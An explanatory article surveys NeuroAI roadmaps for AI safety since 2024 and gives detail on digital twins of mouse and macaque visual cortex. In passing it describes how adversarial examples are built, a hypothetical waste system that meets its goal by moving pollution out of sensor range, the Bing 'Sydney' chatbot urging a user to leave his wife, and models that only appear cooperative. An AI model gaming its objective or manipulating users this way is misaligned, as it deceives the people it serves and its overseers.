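# NeuroAI research roadmaps for AI safety since 2024

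## Where the idea of learning AI safety from the brain came from

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to build or understand artificial intelligence (AI), and AI to understand the brain. For most of its history, its researchers wanted more capable machines. Since 2024, some of them have argued that studying the brain can also make AI systems safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap from the philanthropic Amaranth Foundation and its academic partners, presents that view most fully.

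Mineault and colleagues start from the observation that people are the only known generally intelligent agents. People mostly perceive the world correctly, even in unfamiliar conditions. They explore safely, infer what speakers mean from what they say, and cooperate well enough to run societies. Mineault and colleagues attribute these traits to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. If they are right, someone who found out how the brain produces these traits might be able to build them into a machine.

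Mineault and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that people are not safe, citing war, systematic bias and favouritism towards family or political allies. Their roadmap therefore proposes copying only the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation. Baldi and Segerie start from the same objection in *The parallels between natural and artificial intelligence safety*. They argue that human history shows natural intelligence is dangerous, and that both nature and human societies have had to add layers of defence against it.

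That answer is reasonable, but it depends on researchers knowing which parts of the brain produce which traits, and for now they mostly don't. Some of human good conduct also presumably comes from courts, neighbours and the fact that no single person is much stronger than everyone else, and a machine with a human-like brain would not automatically be subject to these constraints. So the argument looks better for perception than for conduct, since a monkey's ability to recognise objects in fog doesn't depend on such constraints.

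### How AI systems go wrong

Most modern AI systems are neural networks: layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths, or weights, change during training. A loss function is the quantity that training reduces. For a network that labels images, the usual choice is

L = −log p

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network gives a photo of a chihuahua a 0.9 probability of being a chihuahua, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over a great many labelled images.

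A reward function is the rule that assigns value to outcomes in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out actions and comes to favour the ones that bring more reward over time. For a system that plays a video game, the reward can be the score. Neuroscientists also use both terms for brains, by analogy, because food and pain act something like rewards and penalties. But nobody wrote down the brain's reward function the way an engineer writes one for a game-playing program.

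An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss L. To find an adversarial example, an attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and look for a small change δ to the image x that makes L(x + δ) as large as possible, while changing no pixel by more than a tiny amount ε. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Patrick Mineault, the roadmap's lead author, describes a model that correctly labels a photo of Mineault's dog as a chihuahua, but confidently labels it a microwave after faint, carefully chosen noise is added. Mineault adds that bigger datasets and more computing power have not removed the problem, that attackers don't need access to a model's inner workings, and that language models have the weakness too. A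 person sees the same dog in both photos, which is why the brain is interesting here.

A model can also fail without any attacker when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data in its training set. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car behind a truck that drops a crate. A car trained without examples of falling crates may not treat this one as dangerous. A car trained with them may brake hard for an empty plastic bag, because it has learned that things in the air ahead are obstacles but nothing about what bags weigh.

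Safety researchers sort such failures by kind. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced a set of small test worlds for reinforcement learning and divided them into two groups. Each world had a reward that the learner could see and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. A failure was a specification problem if the reward and the score differed, and a robustness problem if they matched. DeepMind's safety team added a third category, assurance, in 2018, and Mineault and colleagues adopted the resulting framework for their roadmap.

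Robustness means that a system copes safely with unexpected inputs, whether they come from an attacker or from ordinary events such as a passing truck. An image classifier that mistakes a chihuahua for a microwave lacks robustness because its designers gave it the right task but it did not perform it correctly.

Specification means stating the right goal. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous waste-management system with the goal "reduce pollution". The system moves the waste to a neighbouring region, beyond the range of its sensors, so the pollution it measures falls. The system has not malfunctioned, but its goal left out something that anyone giving the instruction would have taken for granted.

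Assurance means checking that a system works as intended, and being able to notice when it doesn't. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as systems that human operators can easily analyse and understand. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) consider a medical diagnostic system that proposes a highly unusual plan which the doctors cannot interpret. The plan may be brilliant or very harmful, and the doctors have no good way to tell which without some view of the reasoning behind it.

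Neuroscience could help with each category in a different way. For robustness, researchers hope to copy how animals see. For specification, they hope to learn how people understand what others intend and weigh many desires against each other. For assurance, the methods of neuroscience may be more useful than the brain itself, since neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand complex networks that nobody designed.

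### How researchers measure brain activity

The instruments used to record a brain limit what anyone can copy from it, and each of the common ones misses a lot. Neurons signal to one another mainly with spikes, which are electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second.

An electrode is a fine wire or silicon probe inserted into the brain to record voltage changes from nearby neurons. It detects individual spikes and times them to within a millisecond. Modern probes have hundreds or thousands of recording sites and can follow hundreds of neurons at once, a tiny fraction of the roughly 70 million in a mouse brain. Because the method requires surgery, most recordings come from animals, and the human ones come largely from patients who need electrodes for medical reasons such as epilepsy.

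Calcium imaging records neural activity through a microscope. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it, and researchers can engineer animals whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly as it binds calcium. Filming the glow reveals the activity and exact position of thousands of neurons at once. The glow takes a good fraction of a second to fade, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Most of this work uses mice or young zebrafish, and the zebrafish's transparent bodies let the light through.

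Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly by tracking the oxygen in the blood, which rises over several seconds after the neurons in a region become more active. A typical measurement averages over a cube two or three millimetres on a side, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. But fMRI covers the whole brain and needs no surgery, so healthy volunteers can watch films or listen to stories in the scanner.

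Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is also safe for volunteers. Sensors around the head detect the very weak magnetic fields produced when tens of thousands of neurons carry current in the same direction at once. MEG tracks these fields millisecond by millisecond, but researchers have to infer where in the brain a signal came from, and several answers can fit the same readings.

Most of the detailed brain data come from animals, and most human data are coarse. This is acceptable for studying robust vision, because mice and monkeys can see. But studying how a brain interprets an ambiguous instruction requires human subjects, so researchers have to rely on measurements of blood flow, magnetic fields or behaviour.

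### From capability to safety

Neuroscience has influenced AI from the beginning. Early neural networks were simplified models of neurons. The convolutional networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s trace back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings in the visual cortex of cats, and reinforcement learning came partly from experiments on how animals learn. But by 2017 the two fields were working together less, and four researchers at DeepMind tried to reconnect them.

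Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that ideas from the brain would "accelerate and guide" AI research. They started from the premise that the human brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. The safety roadmap used nearly the same premise seven years later but drew a different conclusion. Hassabis and colleagues reasoned that the space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is enormous and probably contains few that work, so it is worth looking closely at one that does. They expected brains to suggest new algorithms and to provide support for existing ones, since an algorithm found in the brain is probably worth more engineering effort even if it performs poorly at first.

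Replay was one of their best cases. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus repeat the patterns of activity they produced during the run. DeepMind's game-playing program DQN similarly stored past moments of play and learned from them again later, which made its training far more stable. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) repeated the two benefits, both of which concerned building better AI, for a wider audience in *AI and Neuroscience*, a summary for DeepMind's website.

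Hassabis and colleagues wrote nothing about safety. The closest they came was a passage on "virtual brain analytics", their term for using neuroscientists' methods to study artificial networks by recording from single units, disabling parts, and finding the image that most excites a given unit. A safety researcher would now call this assurance, but Hassabis and colleagues presented it as an aid to developing algorithms. Later the same year, Leike and colleagues, also at DeepMind, published their safety test worlds. The two papers have no authors in common.

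The idea of using neuroscience for safety was already in print by then, from people with much less influence over the field. Gopal Sarma, at Emory University's medical school, and Nick Hay, at the AI company Vicarious, first posted *Mammalian Value Systems* in July 2016, a year before the DeepMind review. Sarma and Hay (2016) were concerned with specification. They pictured a household robot that knows meat is nutritious but not how the family feels about the cat, and so cooks the cat. Like many safety researchers at the time, they expected machines to infer human values by watching what people do. Such a machine has to start with a rough guess, and they proposed basing it on the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals. With a better first guess, the machine would need fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

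They acknowledged that this was preliminary. With the psychologist Adam Safron, they soon called for a programme to replicate the neuropsychology findings that such a machine would rely on, because so many results in neighbouring fields had failed to replicate. Sarma and colleagues noted that scientists disagreed on whether emotions are largely innate or largely constructed through social life. By 2018 they had a second reason to connect the fields. Projects to simulate the nervous systems of worms, flies and fish were under way for purely biological reasons. They thought these simulations might lead to powerful AI by a route that safety researchers had barely examined, and they wanted safety work to proceed alongside the projects.

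Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, took up that second concern from about 2021 and made it central. Byrnes writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes's series of online essays, supposes that someone builds an AGI that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain, and asks how anyone could use it safely. Byrnes regards this as an open problem and the machine itself as a threat to prepare for, as engineers prepare for earthquakes. An AGI could run on brain-like learning algorithms and still have goals no human has. This view is very different from the claim that brains are a good model for safe AI. Byrnes would prefer neuroscientists to work out the brain's drives first and the details of how the cortex learns last, because those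 details would help people build AGI much more than they would help make it safe.

Most neuroscientists interested in AI were discussing how to advance it rather than how to make it safe. After a 2020 conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 27 researchers, including Anthony Zador and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, wrote a joint call for investment in NeuroAI. They posted it in October 2022 and published it in *Nature Communications* in March 2023. In the abstract, they gave their purpose as "to accelerate progress in AI". They asked for funding to train researchers in both neuroscience and AI, build a large shared computing platform, and do basic research on neural computation. Their proposed goal was to build artificial animals that behave indistinguishably from real ones.

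They did discuss some problems that matter to safety researchers. Zador and colleagues wrote that AI systems "are not robust", and their example of a falling crate would suit a safety paper as an illustration of an out-of-distribution input. But they presented brittleness as a performance shortcoming that prevented wider reliance on AI. They mentioned ethics briefly, as something for training programmes to cover and funders to oversee. They did not discuss whether a highly capable system might pursue the wrong goal, or how anyone would keep control of it.

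Twenty months later, three of the 27, Anthony Zador, Adam Marblestone and Andreas Tolias, co-wrote the Amaranth roadmap with 12 others. The purpose therefore changed between March 2023 and November 2024, at least for this group. Mineault's account of the reasons begins in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose tested a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot, which went by the name Sydney, wrote of wanting to hack computers, declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Sydney could do little damage because it could only talk. By late 2024, as Mineault points out in The Transmitter, companies were building agents, systems that act on their own, and some language models could already operate a computer. Some researchers wanted developers to build AI only as a tool. Mineault expected commercial pressure to prevent that, and concluded that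 somebody had to work out how to make agents safe. Neuroscientists could plausibly help, since brains evolved to control bodies that act.

Mineault also cites a decade of heavy spending on tools for recording from brains, and new non-profits set up to build more of them. It began to seem that a well-funded project could tackle questions that had been out of reach, such as why people resist adversarial examples.

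NeuroAI researchers probably turned to safety partly because the old case for their field, that neuroscience would make AI more capable, had become harder to make by 2024. Language models had improved enormously through more data and computing power, with very little recent neuroscience. The month the roadmap appeared, the host of a podcast from The Transmitter (2024) introduced an interview with Zador by raising the question of how much value, if any, neuroscience had provided. Zador defended neuroscience, and used "alignment", the safety field's term for getting AI to pursue what people want, to describe how animals balance many objectives at once. A neuroscientist looking for something AI still lacked could find it more easily in safety than in raw performance. This motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to check carefully whether a given proposal was designed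 for safety or is an older project with a new label.

Mineault and colleagues partly anticipate the worry by stating a preference for approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. Neither the 2017 review nor the 2023 call includes this test. Their focus on safety also led them to want to study more of the brain. Hassabis and colleagues had focused on the brain's goals and algorithms and set aside its biological machinery, arguing that only what works matters in engineering. Mineault and colleagues include the machinery because nobody can yet say which details make people safe, and a simplified copy might leave those details out.

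Their test is hard to apply because the same improvement, such as a vision system's ability to handle fog and falling crates, can make a system both safer and a better product. Many researchers in the field still want better products. For example, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a more recent roadmap, is again about using neuroscience to overcome the limitations of current AI.

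## The 2024 NeuroAI for AI Safety roadmap and the documents that followed

The Amaranth Foundation released its roadmap on 27 November 2024. Mineault and colleagues set out to write a technical overview, which grew to about 100 pages because they found the relevant research spread across fields that rarely overlapped.

Fourteen people wrote the first version. Three worked at Amaranth, four at Basis (a non-profit that builds AI around probabilistic reasoning) and two at Stanford. The other five came from the Allen Institute, Yale, New York University, Convergent Research and E11 Bio. Anthony Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, joined them for a revision in April 2025, which added his idea of an evolutionary curriculum to the original seven proposals.

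Several of the authors work on things the roadmap assesses. Andreas Tolias's laboratory at Stanford builds sensory digital twins, which are neural networks trained to predict how neurons in a sensory area respond to any stimulus. E11 Bio is trying to make connectomes (maps of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections) much cheaper. Convergent Research sets up focused research organizations, which the roadmap recommends using. These are non-profits with a fixed term and budget that each build one tool or dataset. Such overlap is normal, since few outsiders could judge how soon anyone will map a mouse brain. But the authors mostly want the work to go ahead, so the roadmap is probably a better guide to what is technically possible than to whether safety money should pay for it. The roadmap received some outside criticism before publication, including from Jan Leike, the lead author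 of DeepMind's safety test worlds.

Mineault and colleagues wrote for two audiences. One is neuroscientists whose research could bear on AI safety, and who want to know which technical directions are open to them. The other is funders of AI safety who are considering neuroscience and want to know what researchers have done and what remains. They took each proposal through the same four steps:

1. Specify the proposal. Many of the ideas existed only in white papers, blog posts and short talks, so this often meant making a vague idea concrete enough to assess.
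2. Judge its impact, by naming the safety risks it could reduce. This is where their preference for safety without much added capability comes in.
3. Judge its feasibility, by working out which tasks, brain areas, animals and recording methods it would need, and how much data.
4. Recommend research or tools that would fill the gaps.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* orders its proposals from the most concrete to the most conceptual, not by how promising they are. A safety funder with money for only one project would still have to compare them on that basis.

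| Proposal | What researchers would do | Safety category | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Build sensory digital twins, find out what makes them robust, and use it in AI | Robustness | Algorithmic |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train models on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, then run them in a simulated body | Simulation | Algorithmic and implementation |
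| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its connectome and recorded activity | Simulation | Implementation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up probabilistic models of human thought | Simulation, assurance | Computational |
| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Train models to represent the world, or reach decisions, more as people do | Specification, robustness | Algorithmic |
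| Use an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI on a sequence of challenges modelled on evolution | Robustness | Computational |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out from brain data and behaviour what brains learn to seek or avoid | Specification | Computational |
| Apply neuroscience methods to interpretability | Study the internal parts of AI models with tools developed for brains | Assurance | Any |

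The categories come from the 2024 version, except for the evolutionary curriculum's. That proposal came later, and its authors connect it with robust behaviour.

Mineault and colleagues add "simulation" to DeepMind's three categories of robustness, specification and assurance. They use it for proposals that would reproduce a mind along with whatever makes it safe, and so might help with all three. This is the least convincing part of the scheme. Researchers can test whether a proposal to make vision robust prevents the failure it targets, but a proposal to simulate a whole mind has no specific failure to test for. It is also hard to reconcile with their plan to copy only the good parts of human nature. They acknowledge that selective copying is easiest when researchers understand the goal or algorithm behind a trait. For a detailed simulation, they suggest that interpretability tools might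 one day let people find and steer the relevant parts, but they call this speculative.

### Marr's three levels

The table's last column refers to a scheme from David Marr, a vision scientist who argued in a 1982 book that researchers need to understand an information-processing system at three levels. One of his examples was a cash register. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why. The register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the shopper unloads the basket. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts that perform those steps, such as metal wheels or a silicon chip.

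The level at which someone copies a brain makes a large practical difference. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to be as careful around small children as most adults are. At the computational level, the engineer would find out what adults are trying to achieve around children and give the robot the same objective, using any algorithm that works. At the algorithmic level, the engineer would also copy how the brain represents a child and predicts what the child will do next. At the implementation level, the engineer would copy neurons and connections in detail and expect the robot to be careful as a result.

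Mineault and colleagues placed six of the proposals on these levels in 2024. They did not place interpretability or the evolutionary curriculum, so the table lists those two where they seem to fit best. Interpretability is a set of methods usable at any level. A curriculum determines which problems a learner has to solve but not how it solves them, so it is mostly at the computational level.

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" recommends studying the brain at every level, on the grounds that each level constrains the others. It predicts that detailed simulation is many years away and would be very wasteful of computing power, but it still includes the brain's biological machinery. This is a sensible hedge, but it is expensive and gives little help to someone who has to decide what to drop.

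### What the roadmap recommends

The revised roadmap ends with five projects for a coordinated effort over the next seven years. Its authors think that each would suit a national laboratory, a focused research organization, another research non-profit or an ambitious start-up:

- Better devices for recording from brains, including electrodes that can stay in place for a long time and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow.
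- Large-scale recordings of animals and people behaving naturally, including data that many sites collect from people and pool.
- Detailed virtual animals with bodies and environments, which researchers could later extend to simulate an evolutionary curriculum.
- Reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that treats each neuron as a single point without any shape.
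- Large general-purpose models that predict neural activity across many species.

The authors leave three other lines of work to ordinary academic research: neural data augmentation (training an AI model on its usual task while also training its internal activity to resemble recorded brain activity), better tools for mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour through its internal parts), and benchmarks that test whether AI models represent things as people do.

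All five big projects produce neuroscience tools, data or simulations, while the three academic lines are much closer to changing or checking an AI system. Mineault and colleagues explain this order. They accept the common criticism that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to affect AI, and they blame a shortage of data and tools. By their estimate, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months.

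At the current rate, electrode recordings would grow about 2.5-fold over the roadmap's seven years. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" suggests that enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time to two years, which would give about 11-fold growth. AI computing power would grow somewhere between 340-fold and 16,000-fold over the same period, so brain recording would fall further behind AI even at the faster rate. This matters a lot if the aim is to keep drawing safety lessons for the newest AI systems. It may not matter for a fixed target, such as explaining how a monkey recognises objects in fog, because the amount of data needed for that doesn't increase as AI models get bigger.

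The roadmap's recommendations do not include a budget. Instead, Mineault and colleagues offer what they call a "default good" argument that even if the work does little for AI safety, it will still help neuroscientists run cheaper experiments and may speed up treatments for brain disease. This is a good argument for a foundation that already funds neuroscience, as Amaranth does, but it should matter much less to a safety funder, who could spend the same money on other safety research.

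Seven years is also long compared with some AI forecasts. Amaranth later issued a request for information on what neuroscience should do if AGI arrives within about three years. On that timeline, most of the five big projects would finish too late to influence the first AGI systems, except through partial results. The three academic lines of research look better suited to it, since a small team can run a useful experiment on existing data in months.

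### Later proposals with safety as a central aim

Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, who co-wrote the roadmap, soon estimated the cost of one part of it in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal in a collection from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. They ask Congress for $150 million over five years, through the National Science Foundation (NSF), to map five small-mammal brains. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest would cover running costs.

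Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne think this shapes a model's outward behaviour but leaves its internal drives untouched, much as a sociopath can learn to seem cooperative. In mammals, circuits deep in the brain produce several reward signals, which sometimes compete, and these signals push the animals towards bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has completely mapped those circuits in any mammal. The five brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms monogamous pairs), a territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Researchers could compare them to look for wiring that varies with social behaviour.

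This plan is much easier to evaluate than the roadmap because it has yearly milestones, such as a complete male mouse connectome by the end of the second year, so a funder could tell early if it was failing. It gives less detail on how a wiring diagram would become a reward function for an AI model. AI laboratories would get an online viewer in the third year, and alignment researchers would get a public event in the fourth to search for useful circuits. That may be enough to start with, but it leaves the hardest step to the event's participants.

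A 2025 call for proposals from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, covered more of the roadmap. It invited work on fine-tuning AI with neural and behavioural data, on interpretability, and on "lo-fi" brain emulations, which would simulate human-like thinking without copying the brain's full structure. It also sought brain–computer interfaces to help people work with AI, which are not among Amaranth's eight proposals.

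Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, propose changing the design of AI models directly by adding three things they consider important in brains: actions, a hierarchy of reusable parts, and memory for particular events. They give the example of a language model that can produce the sentence "This avocado is soft" but has learned about softness only from other words, never from squeezing an avocado. In their design, one set of networks chooses actions and sends a copy of each to a separate set, which predicts what will happen next. They expect a system that learns from the results of its own actions to detect when its predictions break basic physics, and so to invent fewer facts.

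Rao and colleagues include safety in their paper's subtitle. A model that understands the physical world, plans at several scales and remembers its past would probably make fewer mistakes. But it would also be a far more capable agent, and understanding physics better would not improve its goals.

### Government-backed roadmaps

Safety has a much smaller place in the plans from US government agencies. *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025), from the National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative, includes a ten-year NeuroAI programme. The programme would spend two years on small exploratory grants, three on selecting the best approaches, and five on turning those into medical and other applications. In the selection phase, panels would favour models with biological relevance, energy efficiency, scalability and clinical potential. These criteria do not include safety in the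 sense of controlling a capable AI system. The programme handles risk mainly as neuroethics, including patient privacy, consent and bias in AI tools.

The NSF held its own NeuroAI workshop in August 2025, with about seventy researchers and programme managers. Zador, Jean-Marc Fellous and Terrence Sejnowski led the resulting paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which appeared in April 2026. They and their co-authors identify three gaps in current AI that they doubt scaling alone will close. First, AI systems struggle to act in the physical world. No robot can reliably clear a dinner table, even though a model can pass the bar exam. Second, most models stop learning when their training ends, which makes them brittle in new conditions. Third, AI uses a great deal of energy and data. The paper estimates that training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human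 brain for about 285,000 years.

Each gap has goals for up to five, ten and twenty years. "Ethics and safety" has one paragraph, in a list of conditions that would help the field progress, which also includes training and access to hardware. The paragraph covers liability for robots and prosthetics, the manipulation of users by systems that model emotions, and the difficulty of certifying a machine that keeps learning after its release.

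The discussion of robots has better safety material. A longer workshop report from January 2026, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*, raises the question of how to build certifiably safe robots. The April paper proposes copying the layered control of animal bodies, in which a spinal reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove before the cortex has worked out what happened. A robot's lower layers could follow simple rules whose effects engineers can prove in advance, while its upper layers learn freely. An engineer could then guarantee that an arm never exceeds a certain force, whatever the learned planner outputs. This contributes to assurance, but only for harms that someone can specify as a physical limit, so it would not stop an AI office assistant from misleading its user.

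The two communities still want to build some of the same things. The April paper describes a coarse simulation of the whole mouse brain as feasible within five years and proposes using it to study how wiring supports learning and behaviour. It notes that "a mapped connectome does not by itself yield behavior" and that researchers will also need physiological recordings and a model of the body. The Amaranth paper proposes a simulated mouse cortex within seven years and counts it as safety research. Most of the scientific work would be the same in both cases, so its value for safety depends on how people use the simulation.

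## Digital twins of the visual cortex

The roadmap's first proposal is to find out how animals see so reliably and build the answer into AI. Researchers can't run many experiments on one brain, because a recording session usually lasts an hour or a few and the animal gets tired. Mineault and colleagues recommend an intermediate step, the sensory digital twin, which is a model that predicts the neurons' responses. A researcher with an accurate twin could show it a million images overnight, or disable parts of it to see what changes, and go back to the animal only to check the interesting results.

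Most research on digital twins, and nearly all the evidence about how well they work, concerns vision in mice and macaques. Researchers have also built twins for hearing in rats and ferrets and for the sense of limb position in macaques.

### How researchers build a twin

The first step is to record many neurons while an animal looks at many pictures. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) used calcium imaging to record 29,608 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of six mice. V1 is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The mice saw between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images at 7.5 a second, which takes between 70 minutes and two hours. The researchers showed 500 of the images ten times each and set them aside for testing.

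The second step is to train a network with two parts, a core and a readout. The core is shared across all neurons and turns the image into a set of features, such as the strength of a vertical edge at each location. The readout has a separate set of weights for each neuron, which turns those features into a predicted response. For example, one neuron's readout might put a large positive weight on vertical edges in the upper left of the image and a small negative weight on fine texture there.

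Training adjusts the core and the readouts together, much as it adjusts an image classifier, but the network learns to predict neural responses instead of what is in the picture. Many twins also take the animal's pupil size, eye position or running speed as input, because a mouse's visual neurons respond differently when the mouse is alert or moving.

The third step is to test the twin on images it has never seen. A plain measure of error would be unfair here, because a neuron's response varies even when the animal sees the same image twice, and no model of the image could predict that variation. The usual score is therefore the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE), the share of a neuron's repeatable response that a model predicts:

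FEVE = 1 − (E − N) / (V − N)

V is the total variance of the neuron's responses, N is the variance between repeats of the same image, and E is the twin's average squared error. If V is 10, N is 4 and E is 5.5, the twin explains only 45% of the total variance. But only 6 of the 10 units of variance are predictable (V − N), and the twin does not explain 1.5 of those (E − N), so its FEVE is 75%.

Researchers use the repeated test images to estimate N. They also use them to identify which neurons respond reliably, and often drop the rest. The minimodel team kept 14,504 neurons, about half of its sample, so a high average FEVE applies only to the more reliable half.

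### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies and found that a twin's accuracy rises with recording time along an S-shaped curve:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant a sets how steeply accuracy rises, and c sets how early the rise begins. Extended to an FEVE of 80%, the fitted curves project recording times of 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4, a later visual area whose neurons respond to more complex shapes and textures.

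A session with modern probes lasts three or four hours at most, but one session could supply enough data for a digital twin of macaque V1. V4 would need electrodes that stay in place for a long time, or a method such as calcium imaging that can find the same neurons again on later days. These projections are rough because the ten studies used different images and data processing, and mostly tested each twin on the same kind of images it was trained on, which is the easiest test.

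The S-shape has an explanation, at least in a simple case. Suppose the core is already correct, and only a readout with M weights remains to be learned from N noisy observations. If the noise has v times the variance of the signal, Mineault and colleagues show that

FEVE ≈ N / (N + Mv)

With 100 weights and noise ten times the signal, 1,000 observations give an FEVE of 50% and 4,000 give 80%. This formula is another way of writing the same S-curve, with the slope a equal to 1.

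A wrong core is a worse problem than a shortage of data. For example, a neuron may fire at any vertical edge, whether the bright side is on the left or the right. If the twin's core only passes on the brightness of each pixel, readout weights that produce a high prediction for bright-left edges will produce a low one for bright-right edges, and vice versa. No set of weights gives a high prediction for both, so more recording wouldn't help. To model this neuron, the core has to contain a feature that ignores which side is bright.

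Mineault and colleagues simulated this and found that a wrong core scales down the whole curve. If C is the highest FEVE that a given core allows, then

FEVE = C × σ(a log t + b log C + c)

A core with a ceiling of 0.6 cannot produce an FEVE above 60%. The extra term b log C also slows learning, because whatever the core misses acts as additional noise for the readout.

The core's ceiling also improves with data, but much more slowly. Using mouse V1 results that Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues published in 2021, Mineault and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. To see what the difference means, it helps to rewrite the S-curve in terms of odds:

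FEVE / (1 − FEVE) = e^c × t^a

Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1 to 4, so the data must grow by a factor of 4^(1/a), which is about 3.4 for the readout and about 10,000 for the core.

This calculation assumes natural logarithms, which is very likely right because the link between the simple formula and the S-curve only holds with them. With base 10, the factors would be about 17 and nearly 2 billion.

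For the core, recording time multiplied by the number of neurons has to grow, so laboratories can pool sessions and animals. Even so, a 10,000-fold increase is about 13 doublings, or 21 years at the current growth rate of imaging. This is not a forecast, because it extrapolates far beyond the data from one dataset and one kind of network, and a better-designed core might learn faster. But the amount of data needed explains why the field moved from building a new twin for every experiment to training one core on many animals and reusing it.

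### A core that transfers between mice

The best-known test of that approach is *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (*Nature*, 2025). Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons from 14 mice while the mice watched natural videos on a monitor. Each mouse had its head held still but could walk on a treadmill.

Wang and colleagues' network has a core, readouts and two further modules. A perspective module uses eye tracking to work out what the screen looked like from the mouse's position, and a modulation module takes in pupil size and running speed. Removing either module reduced accuracy by under 3%, and the team attributes most of the improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset.

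They trained the core on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of video and around 66,000 neurons from six visual areas. Then they froze it and fitted only the other three modules to each new mouse, using between 4 and 76 minutes of video. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on each new mouse alone.

Accuracy here is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise. Models that used the shared core passed 0.65 for the typical neuron in every new mouse after less than 30 minutes of video, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

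More surprisingly, the twins, trained only on natural videos, also predicted responses to still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of dots that drift together. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of training with the shared core did as well as more than an hour without it. The twins also reproduced the preferences of individual neurons. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for lines at a particular angle, the preferred angle in the twin typically differed from that in the animal by 4 degrees.

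Wang and colleagues then built a twin of a mouse from MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then sliced the tissue to map its wiring. Because the mouse is dead, the twin is the only way to run new visual experiments on those neurons. Each neuron's readout has 512 feature weights. Using these weights, a simple classifier correctly identified which of four visual areas a neuron came from 68% of the time (25% by chance) and which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to 32% of the time (9% by chance). The twin wasn't trained on anatomy, so its weights apparently reflect real properties of the neurons.

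This is strong evidence that mice share enough visual processing for one core to serve many of them. The twins' accuracy is still well short of the roadmap's target. Mineault and colleagues convert correlations to FEVE by squaring them, so a correlation of 0.65 is an FEVE of about 42%. In the MICrONS mouse, the twins of the different recording sessions had correlations between 0.58 and 0.76, or FEVEs of roughly 34% to 58%. The twins also only cover a mouse that watches a screen and has no task to perform.

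### Testing a twin's predictions in the animal

A twin can predict responses to ordinary images accurately but fail on the unusual ones that interest a researcher. Inception loops test for this. The researcher records neurons and trains a twin on the recordings. The researcher then picks one neuron and, keeping the twin's weights fixed, adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make the neuron's predicted response as large as possible. Attackers use the same method to make adversarial examples, but they maximize a classifier's error instead of a neuron's firing rate. Finally, the researcher shows the resulting image to the same animal and measures whether the real neuron fires as strongly as the twin predicted.

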